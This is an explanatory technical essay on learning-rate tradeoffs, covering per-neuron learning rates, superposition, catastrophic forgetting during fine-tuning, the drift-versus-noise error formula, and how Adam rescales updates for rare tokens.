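# Learning-rate tradeoffs in neural network training and whether they can target specific concepts

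## What would it mean to target a concept with a learning rate?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network repeatedly produces an output, a loss function scores how wrong that output is, and the training algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that would have improved the score. The learning rate sets the size of those nudges. A training run usually has one learning rate for the whole network, though that rate may change during training.

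Different parts of a neural network can have different learning rates. Researchers have found individual neurons that seem to respond to one recognisable thing, such as French text. Could a developer make a network learn about French faster or slower by changing the learning rate of only those neurons? Answering this requires some technical terms, many of which researchers use loosely.

### The update rule

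Gradient descent, the procedure behind nearly all modern training, changes each weight w by the rule

w ← w − η·g

where η (eta) is the learning rate and g is the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as w increases. Suppose a weight stands at 0.50 and its gradient is 2. With η = 0.01 the weight moves to 0.48, and with η = 0.1 it moves to 0.30. The gradient supplies the direction, and η only scales the step.

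Computing g over all the training data at every step would take too long, so the algorithm averages it over a mini-batch, a small random sample of examples. Each step draws a different sample, which makes g partly random. A large η makes the weights vary more with this randomness, while a small η averages it out over many steps but makes the weights slower to adapt to real changes in the data.

A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is its activation, and the neuron "fires" when this number is high. Its incoming weights determine when it fires, and its outgoing weights determine how that affects later layers. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million weights, a neuron of the kind that interests most researchers has 768 incoming weights, 768 outgoing weights and a bias (a constant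 added to the sum), which together make up about one eighty-thousandth of the model.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on much less data, to adapt it to a task or bring it up to date. It uses the same update rule. Most of what follows concerns fine-tuning, because a developer can't look for the French neurons until training has produced some.

### Concepts and neurons

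Here, a concept is a property, fact or topic that a person would recognise and that the network represents in some form. Much of the literature uses the word "feature" instead. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) define a feature as a property of the input that most humans would recognise, and note that the field has no agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and thought it unwise to commit to one early, partly because a network may rely on properties that humans do not yet understand.

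A monosemantic neuron responds to only one concept. A standard example is a neuron that responds to French text. Gurnee and colleagues looked for one in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and tested it by fixing its activation at zero. In a model with 70 million weights, this raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and left other text almost unaffected. In a model with 6.9 billion weights, doing the same to one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Even the French neuron is not perfectly monosemantic, since it also fires on French names in text that is not French.

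A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Anthropic's announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity* describes one in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers have checked in image models whether such neurons detect a subtle property that their inputs share. AISafety.info, an introductory site, describes a neuron that fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It does not fire on snakes or ferrets, which it should if it were detecting sleekness.

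The usual explanation for neurons like these is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions across many neurons. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a small network trained to pass five concepts through a layer of two numbers. When the concepts were often present together, the network kept the two most important, gave each its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five as directions arranged in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so when one concept is present, each of its neighbours also registers at nearly a third of that concept's strength. The network tolerates or filters out this interference because neighbouring concepts are rarely present together.

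To undo the mixing, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much smaller network that takes the first network's activations as input. Its encoder maps an activation vector x to a longer list of numbers, f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc), where σ is a non-linear function that leaves most entries at zero. Its decoder rebuilds x as W_dec·f + b_dec. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and having many active entries, so each x is rebuilt as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2 small, and one of the features they describe represents Einstein.

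Even if an SAE finds a clean feature for French, a developer cannot simply turn up that feature's learning rate. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that an SAE finds directions in the activations but does not describe the mechanism that produces and uses those activations, and the model's weights are part of that mechanism. The French feature has weights inside the SAE but none of its own inside the model, so the developer still has to work out which of the model's weights are responsible for it.

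### Forgetting and unlearning

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a network trains on new data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) demonstrated it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They trained a network to read handwritten digits whose pixels they had shuffled in one fixed way, then trained it on digits shuffled in another. Under ordinary gradient descent, the network kept getting worse at the first task as it trained on the second. They attribute this to the second task changing weights that the first depends on.

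Sources disagree about how much the network loses. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites cases in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored the lost ability. A fall in the score is therefore weak evidence that the weights no longer hold a concept. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the old knowledge is destroyed and the damage is irreversible without retraining, which seems too strong.

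Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest. For example, a company might want its model to stop reproducing one person's home address but still write ordinary letters. However, an unlearned fact may only be hidden. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods and finds that reported success depends partly on whether and how the evaluator tries to recover the removed knowledge.

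### The proposal

Let S be the set of weights that belong to the neurons holding a concept. The proposal is to replace the single learning rate η with one rate per weight,

w_i ← w_i − η_i·g_i, with η_i = k·η for weights in S and η_i = η for all the others.

With k = 1, this is ordinary training. To update a concept quickly, a developer could set k = 10, which moves the chosen weights ten times as far for the same gradient. To protect it, they could set k = 0.1, which moves the weights a tenth as far, or k = 0, which is a gradient mask and doesn't move them at all. They might want a high k for whatever holds the names of current office-holders, which change every few years, and a low k for French grammar, which hardly changes.

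Choosing S means choosing which neurons to include and which of their weights. A neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have different functions, so "raise the neuron's learning rate" could refer to either set or both. Raising the rate on only the French neuron's outgoing weights would speed up changes in what the model does once it has detected French, while the detector would keep changing at its usual pace. Raising the rate on the incoming weights would speed up changes in what counts as French.

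The factor k also contains no information about the concept. If the developer wants the model to learn that a country has a new president, that information has to come from the fine-tuning examples, through g. The local learning rate only makes some weights respond more than others to whatever the examples contain, including any mistakes.

Steering differs from all this because it changes activations while the model is running and leaves the weights as they were. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), the researcher picks one SAE feature, adds a multiple of the largest activation found in the prompt to that feature's value, and decodes the result back into the model. When this intervention stops, the model behaves as before. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that this local, reversible control distinguishes steering from fine-tuning, which alters the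 model itself. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a first-order equivalence between a change in weights and a shift in activations, but warns that it may fail when the changes are large. A successful steering experiment is therefore a useful hint about where a concept acts, but it does not show that training the nearby weights would change that concept alone.

### Which sense of "monosemantic" matters

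The proposal depends on the idea of a neuron that holds one concept, but researchers disagree about what that means. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in current use for calling a unit monosemantic. A unit may qualify because it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, has behaviour that a short description covers, plays a single causal role, or can't usefully be split further. The same unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The paper argues that only the last two make a unit monosemantic, and that the other three are either evidence of monosemanticity or conveniences for human readers.

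Many studies measure firing because it is the easiest of these to measure. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) divides a neuron's response to its strongest feature by its summed response to all features, and calls the neuron monosemantic if this ratio is above 0.999. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still defines monosemanticity by whether the inputs that strongly activate a unit share a meaning.

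But the inputs that activate a unit can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Arad and colleagues give two examples from Gemma 2, a Google language model. One SAE feature activates strongly on the word "primary", but amplifying it barely changes the topic of the generated text until, at high strength, the text becomes repetitions of "school". Another feature, in a later layer, pushes the model to write about hair, although the words that activate it most are not the hair words it promotes. Features that scored high on both detecting a concept in the input and causing it to appear in the output were rare.

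Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found something similar in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must identify which of two named people receives an object. Some SAE features fired very selectively on particular names, but the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly with fifteen of them switched off at once. More selective features also tended to have less causal effect (correlation −0.56). The sample is small and the task narrow, so that number deserves little weight, but a developer who chose S by selectivity alone could easily choose badly.

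Whether a unit counts as one concept or several depends on how finely one looks. Leask and colleagues, for example, decomposed their Einstein feature into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. For setting learning rates, the right level of detail depends on the aim. A neuron for French as a whole is a good target for protecting French, but a bad one for correcting the gender of a single noun.

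The causal criterion is the one that matters for updating weights. If a neuron fired only on French but later layers barely used its output, freezing its weights would protect very little, because the model's ability to write French would depend on other weights that were still changing at the usual rate. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) applies the causal test directly to the weights of an image generator. It counts a weight as holding a concept if changing the weight changes how well the generated picture matches the concept's name, and it selects weights for which that effect, measured by a gradient, exceeds a threshold. (It confusingly calls these individual weights "concept neurons".) The proposal needs this kind of test, but it also needs a test of whether the weight affects other concepts, because a weight that matters a great deal to one concept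 can matter just as much to twenty others.

### What the proposal needs

Targeting a concept with a local learning rate is only worthwhile if a single rate doesn't suit every weight equally well, and there is decent evidence that it doesn't. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) tried a small fixed rate, which earlier work had recommended to reduce forgetting, and found that it badly hurt learning of the new task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same problem when they held every weight back equally. The network kept more of the old task but could not properly learn the new one. When they instead held back each weight according to its importance to the old task, the network did well on both. They did this with a penalty that pulls weights towards their old values, which is similar to lowering the learning rate but not identical.

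*A Deafening Silence* (2026) comes closer to the proposal. It changed one setting of Adam, a widely used optimiser, for a language model's output layer alone. The change shrinks the steps of weights whose gradients are usually tiny. It removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven stable configurations, without harming the new learning. However, it protected the output weights for all the words that seldom appeared in the new data, which is a much broader target than one concept.

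The other requirement is that the concept have weights of its own. A concept represented by only a few neurons may still share their weights with other concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons whose summed activation picks out the phrase "social security" almost perfectly, but each also fires on many unrelated phrases. A developer could locate that concept without much trouble but could not speed up learning for it alone, because the unrelated phrases depend on the same weights.

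## Why can one learning rate not be both fast and robust to noise?

The tradeoff already appears when there is only one number to learn. Suppose a program estimates a town's electricity demand from meter readings. The true demand θ changes a little at every step, and each reading y contains a random error. The program holds one number x, its current estimate, and moves it part of the way towards each new reading:

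x ← x + η(y − x)

This is gradient descent on the squared error ½(x − y)², whose gradient is x − y. With η = 1, the program copies the latest reading, including its error. With a smaller η, x becomes a weighted average of past readings, in which the reading from k steps ago has weight η(1 − η)^k. At η = 0.5, the latest reading has half of the total weight. At η = 0.1, the latest seven readings together have about half, and at η = 0.01, the latest 69 do. A longer average cancels more of the reading errors, but it also includes more readings from when demand was different.

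To find the size of the resulting error, let r be the variance of the reading errors and q the variance of the change in θ at each step. Call the program's error e = x − θ. When θ moves by w, the error becomes e − w. The update then shrinks that error by a factor of 1 − η and adds η times the reading error v:

e ← (1 − η)(e − w) + ηv

The three random quantities are independent, so their variances add, and the error variance V changes to (1 − η)²(V + q) + η²r. After many steps V settles at a constant value, which is

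V = [(1 − η)²q + η²r] / [η(2 − η)]

The q term is the error from lagging behind the drift, and the r term is the error from following noise. For r = 1 and q = 0.01 they come to:

| Learning rate η | Error from drift | Error from noise | Total V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.493 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.333 | 0.34 |

Setting the derivative of V to zero shows that the best rate satisfies η²r = (1 − η)q. Here, that rate and the resulting V are both about 0.095. The best rate depends only on the ratio of drift to noise, and is close to √(q/r) when the drift is small. If the readings became four times as noisy, the best rate would roughly halve. No choice of η brings the error to zero, because any change in η that reduces one column raises the other.

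The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements, calculates this rate. Before each reading, it computes P, the variance of its error, and uses P/(P + r), the Kalman gain, in place of η. If the filter starts with no information about the true value, its gain in this example begins at 1, falls to 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26 over the next three readings, and eventually settles at 0.095. However, the calculation requires q and r, which nobody knows for the weights of a language model.

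### Two concepts that change at different speeds

Suppose there is also a second quantity that never changes, so q = 0, and its readings are equally noisy. Its steady error is ηr/(2 − η), which falls towards zero as η does. The only drawback of a very low rate is that x takes a long time to reach the right value.

The best shared learning rate for both quantities is about 0.07, which gives a total error of about 0.137. With separate rates of 0.095 for the moving quantity and 0.01 for the static one, the total error is about 0.100, which is 27% lower. Most of the reduction comes from the static quantity, whose error falls from 0.035 to 0.005. The moving quantity's error falls only from 0.101 to 0.095.

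With 99 static quantities and only one that moves, the best shared rate drops to about 0.01, and the error on the moving quantity rises to 0.50, five times what it could be. A language model may well be in this position, with a few facts that change, such as the names of office-holders, and many more that don't.

This is the argument for local learning rates, and its arithmetic is correct. It assumes that each concept has its own weights and that someone knows which concept is changing.

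### The same tradeoff with many weights

The statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced the basic method in 1951 to find a fixed target from noisy measurements. Their steps shrink over time, slowly enough to reach the target from any distance and quickly enough for the noise to average out. For example, a step of 1/t at time t makes x the plain average of all readings so far. Shrinking steps fail on a moving target because the program eventually stops responding to it. Engineers who needed to follow changing signals therefore used the least-mean-squares filter, which applies gradient descent to a squared error and usually keeps its learning rate constant.

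Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, give a bound that covers any number of weights. Let x_t be the weights at step t and x*_t the weights that would fit best at that moment. For a constant rate η, the expected squared distance between them satisfies

E‖x_t − x*_t‖² ≲ (1 − μη)^t ‖x_0 − x*_0‖² + ησ²/μ + (Δ/μη)²

where ≲ leaves out a constant factor. Here σ² bounds the variance of the gradient noise, Δ² bounds the expected squared movement of the best weights in one step, and μ is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction. The term with the power t is the optimisation error, meaning what remains of the distance from the starting point, and it dies away faster at a higher rate. The noise term ησ²/μ grows with η. The drift term (Δ/μη)² shrinks as η grows.

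Minimising the last two terms gives the best rate:

η* = (2Δ²/μσ²)^(1/3)

For the electricity example, where μ = 1, σ² = 1 and Δ² = 0.01, this comes to 0.27, nearly three times the 0.095 found above. The two differ because the right rate depends on the pattern of the drift as well as its size. The example assumed that demand wanders at random, so its movements partly cancel. The bound also has to hold for a target that moves in the same direction at every step, and a slow learner falls much further behind such a target. If demand rose by exactly 0.1 per step, the error would be 0.96 at a rate of 0.095 and 0.23 at a rate of 0.27.

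Cutler and colleagues also show that starting at a high rate and decaying toward η* is faster than starting at η*. Each new rate is set midway between the current one and η*. Suppose that the electricity estimate starts ten units from the truth. At a constant rate of 0.095, it takes 35 steps to bring the expected squared error within 0.1 of its floor. It takes only 12 if the first five steps use a rate of 0.5 and the other seven use 0.095. The high rate quickly reduces the distance from the truth, which is the main source of error at first, and the low rate then removes the noise that the high rate added. In their analysis, decay helps only when drift is low relative to noise. When drift is high, the best rate is already about as large as stability allows.

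Curvature limits how high the learning rate η can be before training becomes unstable. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If η exceeds 2/h, that factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last and the weights diverge. When all directions share one rate, the most sharply curved one sets the limit. For example, if curvatures range from 1 to 100, the rate must stay below 0.02, so each step in the flattest direction covers less than 2% of the remaining distance to the minimum. The bound requires the stricter condition η ≤ 1/(2L), where L is the largest curvature.

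The bound also requires strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upwards by at least μ in every direction and so has a single minimum. Neural networks break this assumption because their losses can have many minima and have zero or negative curvature in some directions. With μ = 0, the noise and drift terms are infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee. Its formula for η* can't be applied directly to a language model.

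The qualitative conclusion still seems to hold. Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift*, analysed linear regression, general convex losses and non-convex losses, and found in all three that the best rate typically rises when the data distribution shifts. For non-convex losses, they had to replace the goal of staying near the best weights with the weaker goal of keeping the gradient small. In one illustration, two weights track a target that jumps every 100 steps. Of the four constant rates they plot, from 0.003 to 0.1, the highest produces by far the messiest path but also the lowest total loss.

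### Wrong labels

In experiments on mislabelled data, a high learning rate makes a network more robust to label errors, which appears to contradict this. In *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Tanaka and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random labels on some of the pictures. At a learning rate of 0.02, accuracy on clean test images rose early and then declined as the network fitted the wrong labels. At 0.2, accuracy stayed high for all 120 passes through the data.

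Averaging removes meter errors because each occurs only once, but the same wrong label in a fixed training set comes back on every pass, so averaging over passes preserves it. A large enough network can eventually fit it like any other regularity. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) measured this in small networks that classify handwritten digits. As training went on, the networks' predictions carried more and more information about the particular wrong labels in the training set. For held-out digits with freshly drawn wrong labels, the corresponding information stayed near zero.

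A high learning rate η makes it harder to fit noise exactly, because gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose curvature exceeds the stability limit of 2/η. A function has to bend sharply to pass exactly through a set of erroneous points, and this tends to create high curvature in the loss. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, proved a version of this for two-layer networks with a single input. With n noisy data points, gradient descent cannot settle on an exact fit unless the learning rate is of order 1/n² or smaller, however many neurons the network has. In their simulations, the error against the true function was U-shaped in η, because low rates fitted the noise and very high rates gave functions too simple to fit the true one.

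*Taking a Big Step* (2025) shows that a large learning rate also prevents full memorisation of the training data in denoising score matching, the training method behind many image generators. However, the theory does not guarantee that a large rate improves the generated data.

The protection lasts only as long as the rate stays high. When Tanaka and colleagues started at 0.2 and divided the rate by ten after 200 and 400 passes, the network eventually fitted the wrong labels, even when they had randomised 90% of the labels. Decaying the rate therefore helps remove gradient noise but lets the network learn fixed errors unless training stops soon enough.

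Stopping early relies on the network learning true patterns before it memorises mistakes, which is common but not universal. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning modular arithmetic fitted the wrong answers before the right ones. This happened with several optimisers, and the gap between the two was larger when there were fewer wrong answers. A low learning rate for a single concept therefore helps protect against errors that appear once in a stream of data, but not necessarily against an error that the fine-tuning set repeats.

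### Forgetting in language models

In fine-tuning, the abilities to be preserved are like the static quantity in the example above. The model already has good values for them, and the new data contains little or no information about them, so every update risks making them worse. A lower rate should therefore do less damage. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where a model trains on example answers, a smaller rate greatly reduced the damage to general abilities while performance in the new domain stayed comparable.

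Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) make the case more strongly in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and tested it on nine kinds of prior ability, including coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. On a task that involved calling software tools, training with a lower rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points less than the best setting but kept 9.27 points more of the old abilities. On a chemistry task, choosing the setting by the new-task score alone raised that score by 2.2 points but lowered scores on the old abilities by 7.1. They argue that much of the forgetting in earlier comparisons came from developers choosing settings to gain the last point or two on the new task.

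But the tradeoff remained on their bar-exam task. The setting with the best combined score gained 23.3 points on that task and lost 9.9 on old abilities. When they allowed a loss of at most 3 points, the gain from ordinary fine-tuning fell to 7.3.

The table below shows how much a small fixed rate reduced new learning in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. The task was to learn facts about 200 invented authors from question-and-answer profiles. FINCH, the paper's method, adjusts the rate during training.

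| Model | Method | Accuracy on new facts | Average change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary rate | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B | Small rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B | FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3-8B | Before fine-tuning | 52.8% | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary rate | 83.3% | −9.0 points |
| Llama-3-8B | Small rate | 69.5% | −1.4 points |
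| Llama-3-8B | FINCH | 84.3% | −1.2 points |

For each method they compared with FINCH, the researchers reported the checkpoint that scored highest on the new task. Joshi and colleagues criticise this practice, which may exaggerate how much a model forgets during ordinary fine-tuning. But this way of choosing checkpoints does not explain why the model learned so much less at the small learning rate.

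FINCH is based on a bound on how much one step can raise the loss on old tasks. The bound's leading term is proportional to η√ℓ, where η is the learning rate and ℓ is the loss on the current mini-batch, because a badly predicted batch can produce a larger gradient. FINCH therefore sets η in proportion to 1/√ℓ. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the base rate, and one with a loss of 0.25 gets double, up to a cap. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments used a variant of Adam, which also rescales each weight's step.

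FINCH's rate starts low and rises, whereas Cutler and colleagues recommend a rate that decays. The two are compatible because they suit different starting points. A decaying rate suits weights that start far from their best values and hold nothing worth keeping. Fine-tuning starts with a model that already has most of its abilities, and large early steps towards the new task can damage them. Ideally, the early rate would be high for whatever the new task needs to change and low for everything else, but a single schedule cannot provide both.

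### Is a low rate better, or only slower?

A low rate could reduce forgetting simply because the model has changed less. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) gives some support for this. Its experiments fine-tuned models on data that kept three of six rules and counted how often the models still used the deleted ones. Three learning rates spanning a factor of ten gave different curves over time. The curves coincided when plotted against the number of steps multiplied by the rate, so on this measure a low rate only delayed the forgetting.

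Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, compared models at the same training loss on the fine-tuning data to control for progress. Across four models with about a billion weights each, the versions trained at higher rates still did worse on general tests, and their internal activations had rotated further from those of the original model. To find out why, the researchers measured the rotation and the loss partway along individual updates. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to the length of the step, but the loss fell by less and less. Several short steps can therefore reduce the loss as much as one long step while rotating the activations less.

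Gradient noise is another reason to expect this. At learning rate η, if nothing pulls a weight back, independent noise of variance σ² moves it by a random amount with variance η²σ²T over T steps. Cutting the rate to a tenth and taking ten times as many steps leaves ηT unchanged, so the model makes about the same progress on the new task, but the accumulated variance is only a tenth as large. This matters most for weights that the new data doesn't push in a consistent direction, which may include many that hold old knowledge.

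Training at a lower learning rate takes more computing time. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained very small language models on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until every run reached the same loss. Models fine-tuned at lower rates forgot less English but needed proportionally more steps, and below a certain rate the extra steps brought no further benefit. Joshi and colleagues found that even with a third pass through the data, training at a low rate did not fully catch up with two passes at a higher one. A developer with a fixed budget who chooses a low rate may therefore have to accept somewhat worse performance on the new task.

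Lower learning rates usually cause less forgetting, but there is at least one clear exception. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning examples at two rates. After one pass through the data, the model's score on an instruction-following test had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher rate and to 40.5% at the lower. A second pass at the lower rate raised the score only to 41.6%. The lower-rate runs may have stopped while the model's answer style was still changing, when its old habits were already disrupted and the new ones were not yet reliable. A developer can't assume that a lower rate will preserve the model's old abilities without testing them.

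The learning rate used in pretraining also affects how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues estimated the sharpness of several models, meaning how strongly their loss curves, at different points in pretraining. Sharpness rose as the rate decayed, and the later, sharper checkpoints forgot more in fine-tuning. In one model, SmolLM3, forgetting jumped just when the decay began. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, but *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) varied the peak pretraining rate directly and found that higher peaks gave a better balance of learning and forgetting later, even when they made the pretrained model slightly worse. The same fine-tuning rate can therefore cause much more forgetting in one model than in another.

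Joshi and colleagues tried to detect catastrophic forgetting during training from the weights alone, using several measures such as how far the weights move. None of these measures separated the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that did not. This is mildly encouraging for local learning rates, since it suggests that the total distance matters less than which weights move and in what direction.

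Replay, which mixes old material into the fine-tuning data, is a strong alternative to changing the learning rate. Marek and colleagues found that it let them use a high rate with little forgetting. Text that the model generated itself worked about as well as text from the original training set. Replay did not help much when a small model had already used up nearly all its capacity. In other cases, it adds a gradient that contains information about what the model should keep, which a change in learning rate cannot do.

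## How do optimisers give each weight its own learning rate?

Most language models are trained with Adam or a closely related optimiser (an algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates). These optimisers take one base learning rate η and rescale it separately for each weight. A developer who adjusts learning rates to make a model learn one concept faster is adding a second rescaling, so they need to know what the first one responds to.

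### AdaGrad and Adam

John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer published AdaGrad in 2011. For each weight, it keeps a running total G of the squared gradients and divides every step by the square root of that total:

G_i ← G_i + g_i²

w_i ← w_i − η·g_i / (√G_i + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose one weight's input is present at every step and another's only at every hundredth step. Each weight's gradient is zero when its input is absent, and we assume it is 1 otherwise. After 1,000 steps, the first weight has G = 1,000 and an effective rate of 0.03η. The second has G = 10 and an effective rate of 0.32η, ten times higher.

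AdaGrad's total never shrinks, so its rates only ever fall, which is a problem when the target drifts. RMSProp replaces the total with a fading average. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2015, also keeps a fading average of the gradient itself, known as momentum:

m_i ← β₁·m_i + (1 − β₁)·g_i

v_i ← β₂·v_i + (1 − β₂)·g_i²

w_i ← w_i − η·m̂_i / (√v̂_i + ε)

With the common setting β₁ = 0.9, m mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients. Developers usually set β₂ between 0.95 and 0.999, which makes v an average over roughly the last 20 to 1,000 steps. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so at step t Adam corrects them to m̂ = m/(1 − β₁^t) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂^t).

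The table shows how far the two weights move in 1,000 steps. The Adam row is for β₂ = 0.999, on the assumption that the averages have settled.

| Method | Frequent weight | Rare weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 1,000η | 10η | 100 |
| AdaGrad | 62η | 5η | 12 |
| Adam | 1,000η | 98η | 10 |

The rare weight's average squared gradient is 0.01. Adam divides the weight's steps by the square root of that, 0.1, which makes each step ten times longer. Overall, the rare weight moves a tenth as far as a weight that receives gradients a hundred times as often.

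### One row of weights per word

A per-weight learning rate can target a single token in a language model's embedding table. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model splits text into, and the table holds one row of weights for each. GPT-2 small has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers. The model reads the token "Paris" by looking up its row, so only the rows of tokens in the current batch get a gradient from this lookup. If a developer multiplies the learning rate of the "Paris" row by ten, the model's starting representation of "Paris" changes faster and every other row keeps its usual rate.

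However, the row represents the spelling "Paris", so the city, the Trojan prince and Paris Hilton all share it. Much of what a model can output about the city also depends on later layers, which process every token with the same weights.

The output layer also has one row per token, which it uses to score how likely that token is to come next. The separation between tokens is weaker here because raising one token's probability lowers the others. The loss gradient for a token's score is p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the token comes next and 0 if it doesn't. When "Paris" isn't the next token, its score still gets a small gradient that lowers it. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same table for input and output, so every row gets a gradient at every step.

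### Does Adam's advantage come from rare words?

Adam usually trains language models much faster than plain gradient descent, and rare words seem to be a large part of the reason. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 small with each optimiser and tracked the loss separately for common and rare words (*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*). Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on all of them.

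To test whether frequency was the cause, they changed a dataset of handwritten digits on which both methods normally do well. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which made up half of the data.

The paper explains this with a simple model in which each word k has its own weight and contributes to the loss in proportion to its frequency π_k. After t steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, the error on word k is (1 − ηπ_k)^t times its initial value. The most frequent word limits how large η can be before training becomes unstable. If η is just large enough to learn that word in one step, a word a thousand times rarer needs about 690 steps to halve its error. A single rare word contributes little to the loss, but rare words together make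 up a large share of ordinary text.

Later experiments show that this is not the only cause, and Kunstner and colleagues did not claim it was. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a 160-million-weight model with Adam and with gradient descent with momentum, tuning both carefully. With 1,024 sequences per batch, gradient descent with momentum did worse than Adam, especially on rare words. With 64 per batch, it matched Adam and the extra deficit on rare words disappeared, although the words were just as rare. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that at very small batch sizes, gradient descent was competitive even without momentum.

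In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) removed rare tokens almost entirely by training on the human genome with an alphabet of five symbols, nearly all equally common. Gradient descent still ended with a loss about 11% higher than Adam's. They also trained a model on web text with Adam for some layers and gradient descent for the rest. Using Adam for the embedding table alone closed 33% of the gap between the two optimisers, and using it for the output layer alone closed 69%. Using it for both, along with the normalisation layers, which rescale activations, closed 88%.

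So for ordinary text and large batches, most of Adam's advantage comes from the layers that have one row per token. This fits the rare-word explanation but doesn't prove it, because these layers also differ from the others in other ways.

Adam's faster progress on rare words may also end at the wrong answer. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, analysed a rare token's score in the output layer, which gets a large upward push when the token appears and small downward pushes the rest of the time. The upward push also enters v, so the divisor is largest just when that push arrives. The downward pushes that follow have smaller and smaller divisors. The score therefore settles too low. For RMSProp and a token that appears once every N steps, where N is large, its predicted probability settles at a fraction

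κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), with κ = N(1 − β₂)

of its true frequency. At β₂ = 0.95, this is about 77% for a token that appears every 20 steps and 3% for one that appears every 200. Lowering η does not help, because it shrinks the upward and downward pushes equally. Raising β₂ does. In Kar's small language model, trained on artificial data, Adam gave a typical rare token about a fifteenth of its proper probability at β₂ = 0.95 and nearly all of it at 0.999. Nobody has yet shown how much this matters in large models. Kar expects it mainly in fine-tuning with small batches, where many tokens are absent for long stretches.

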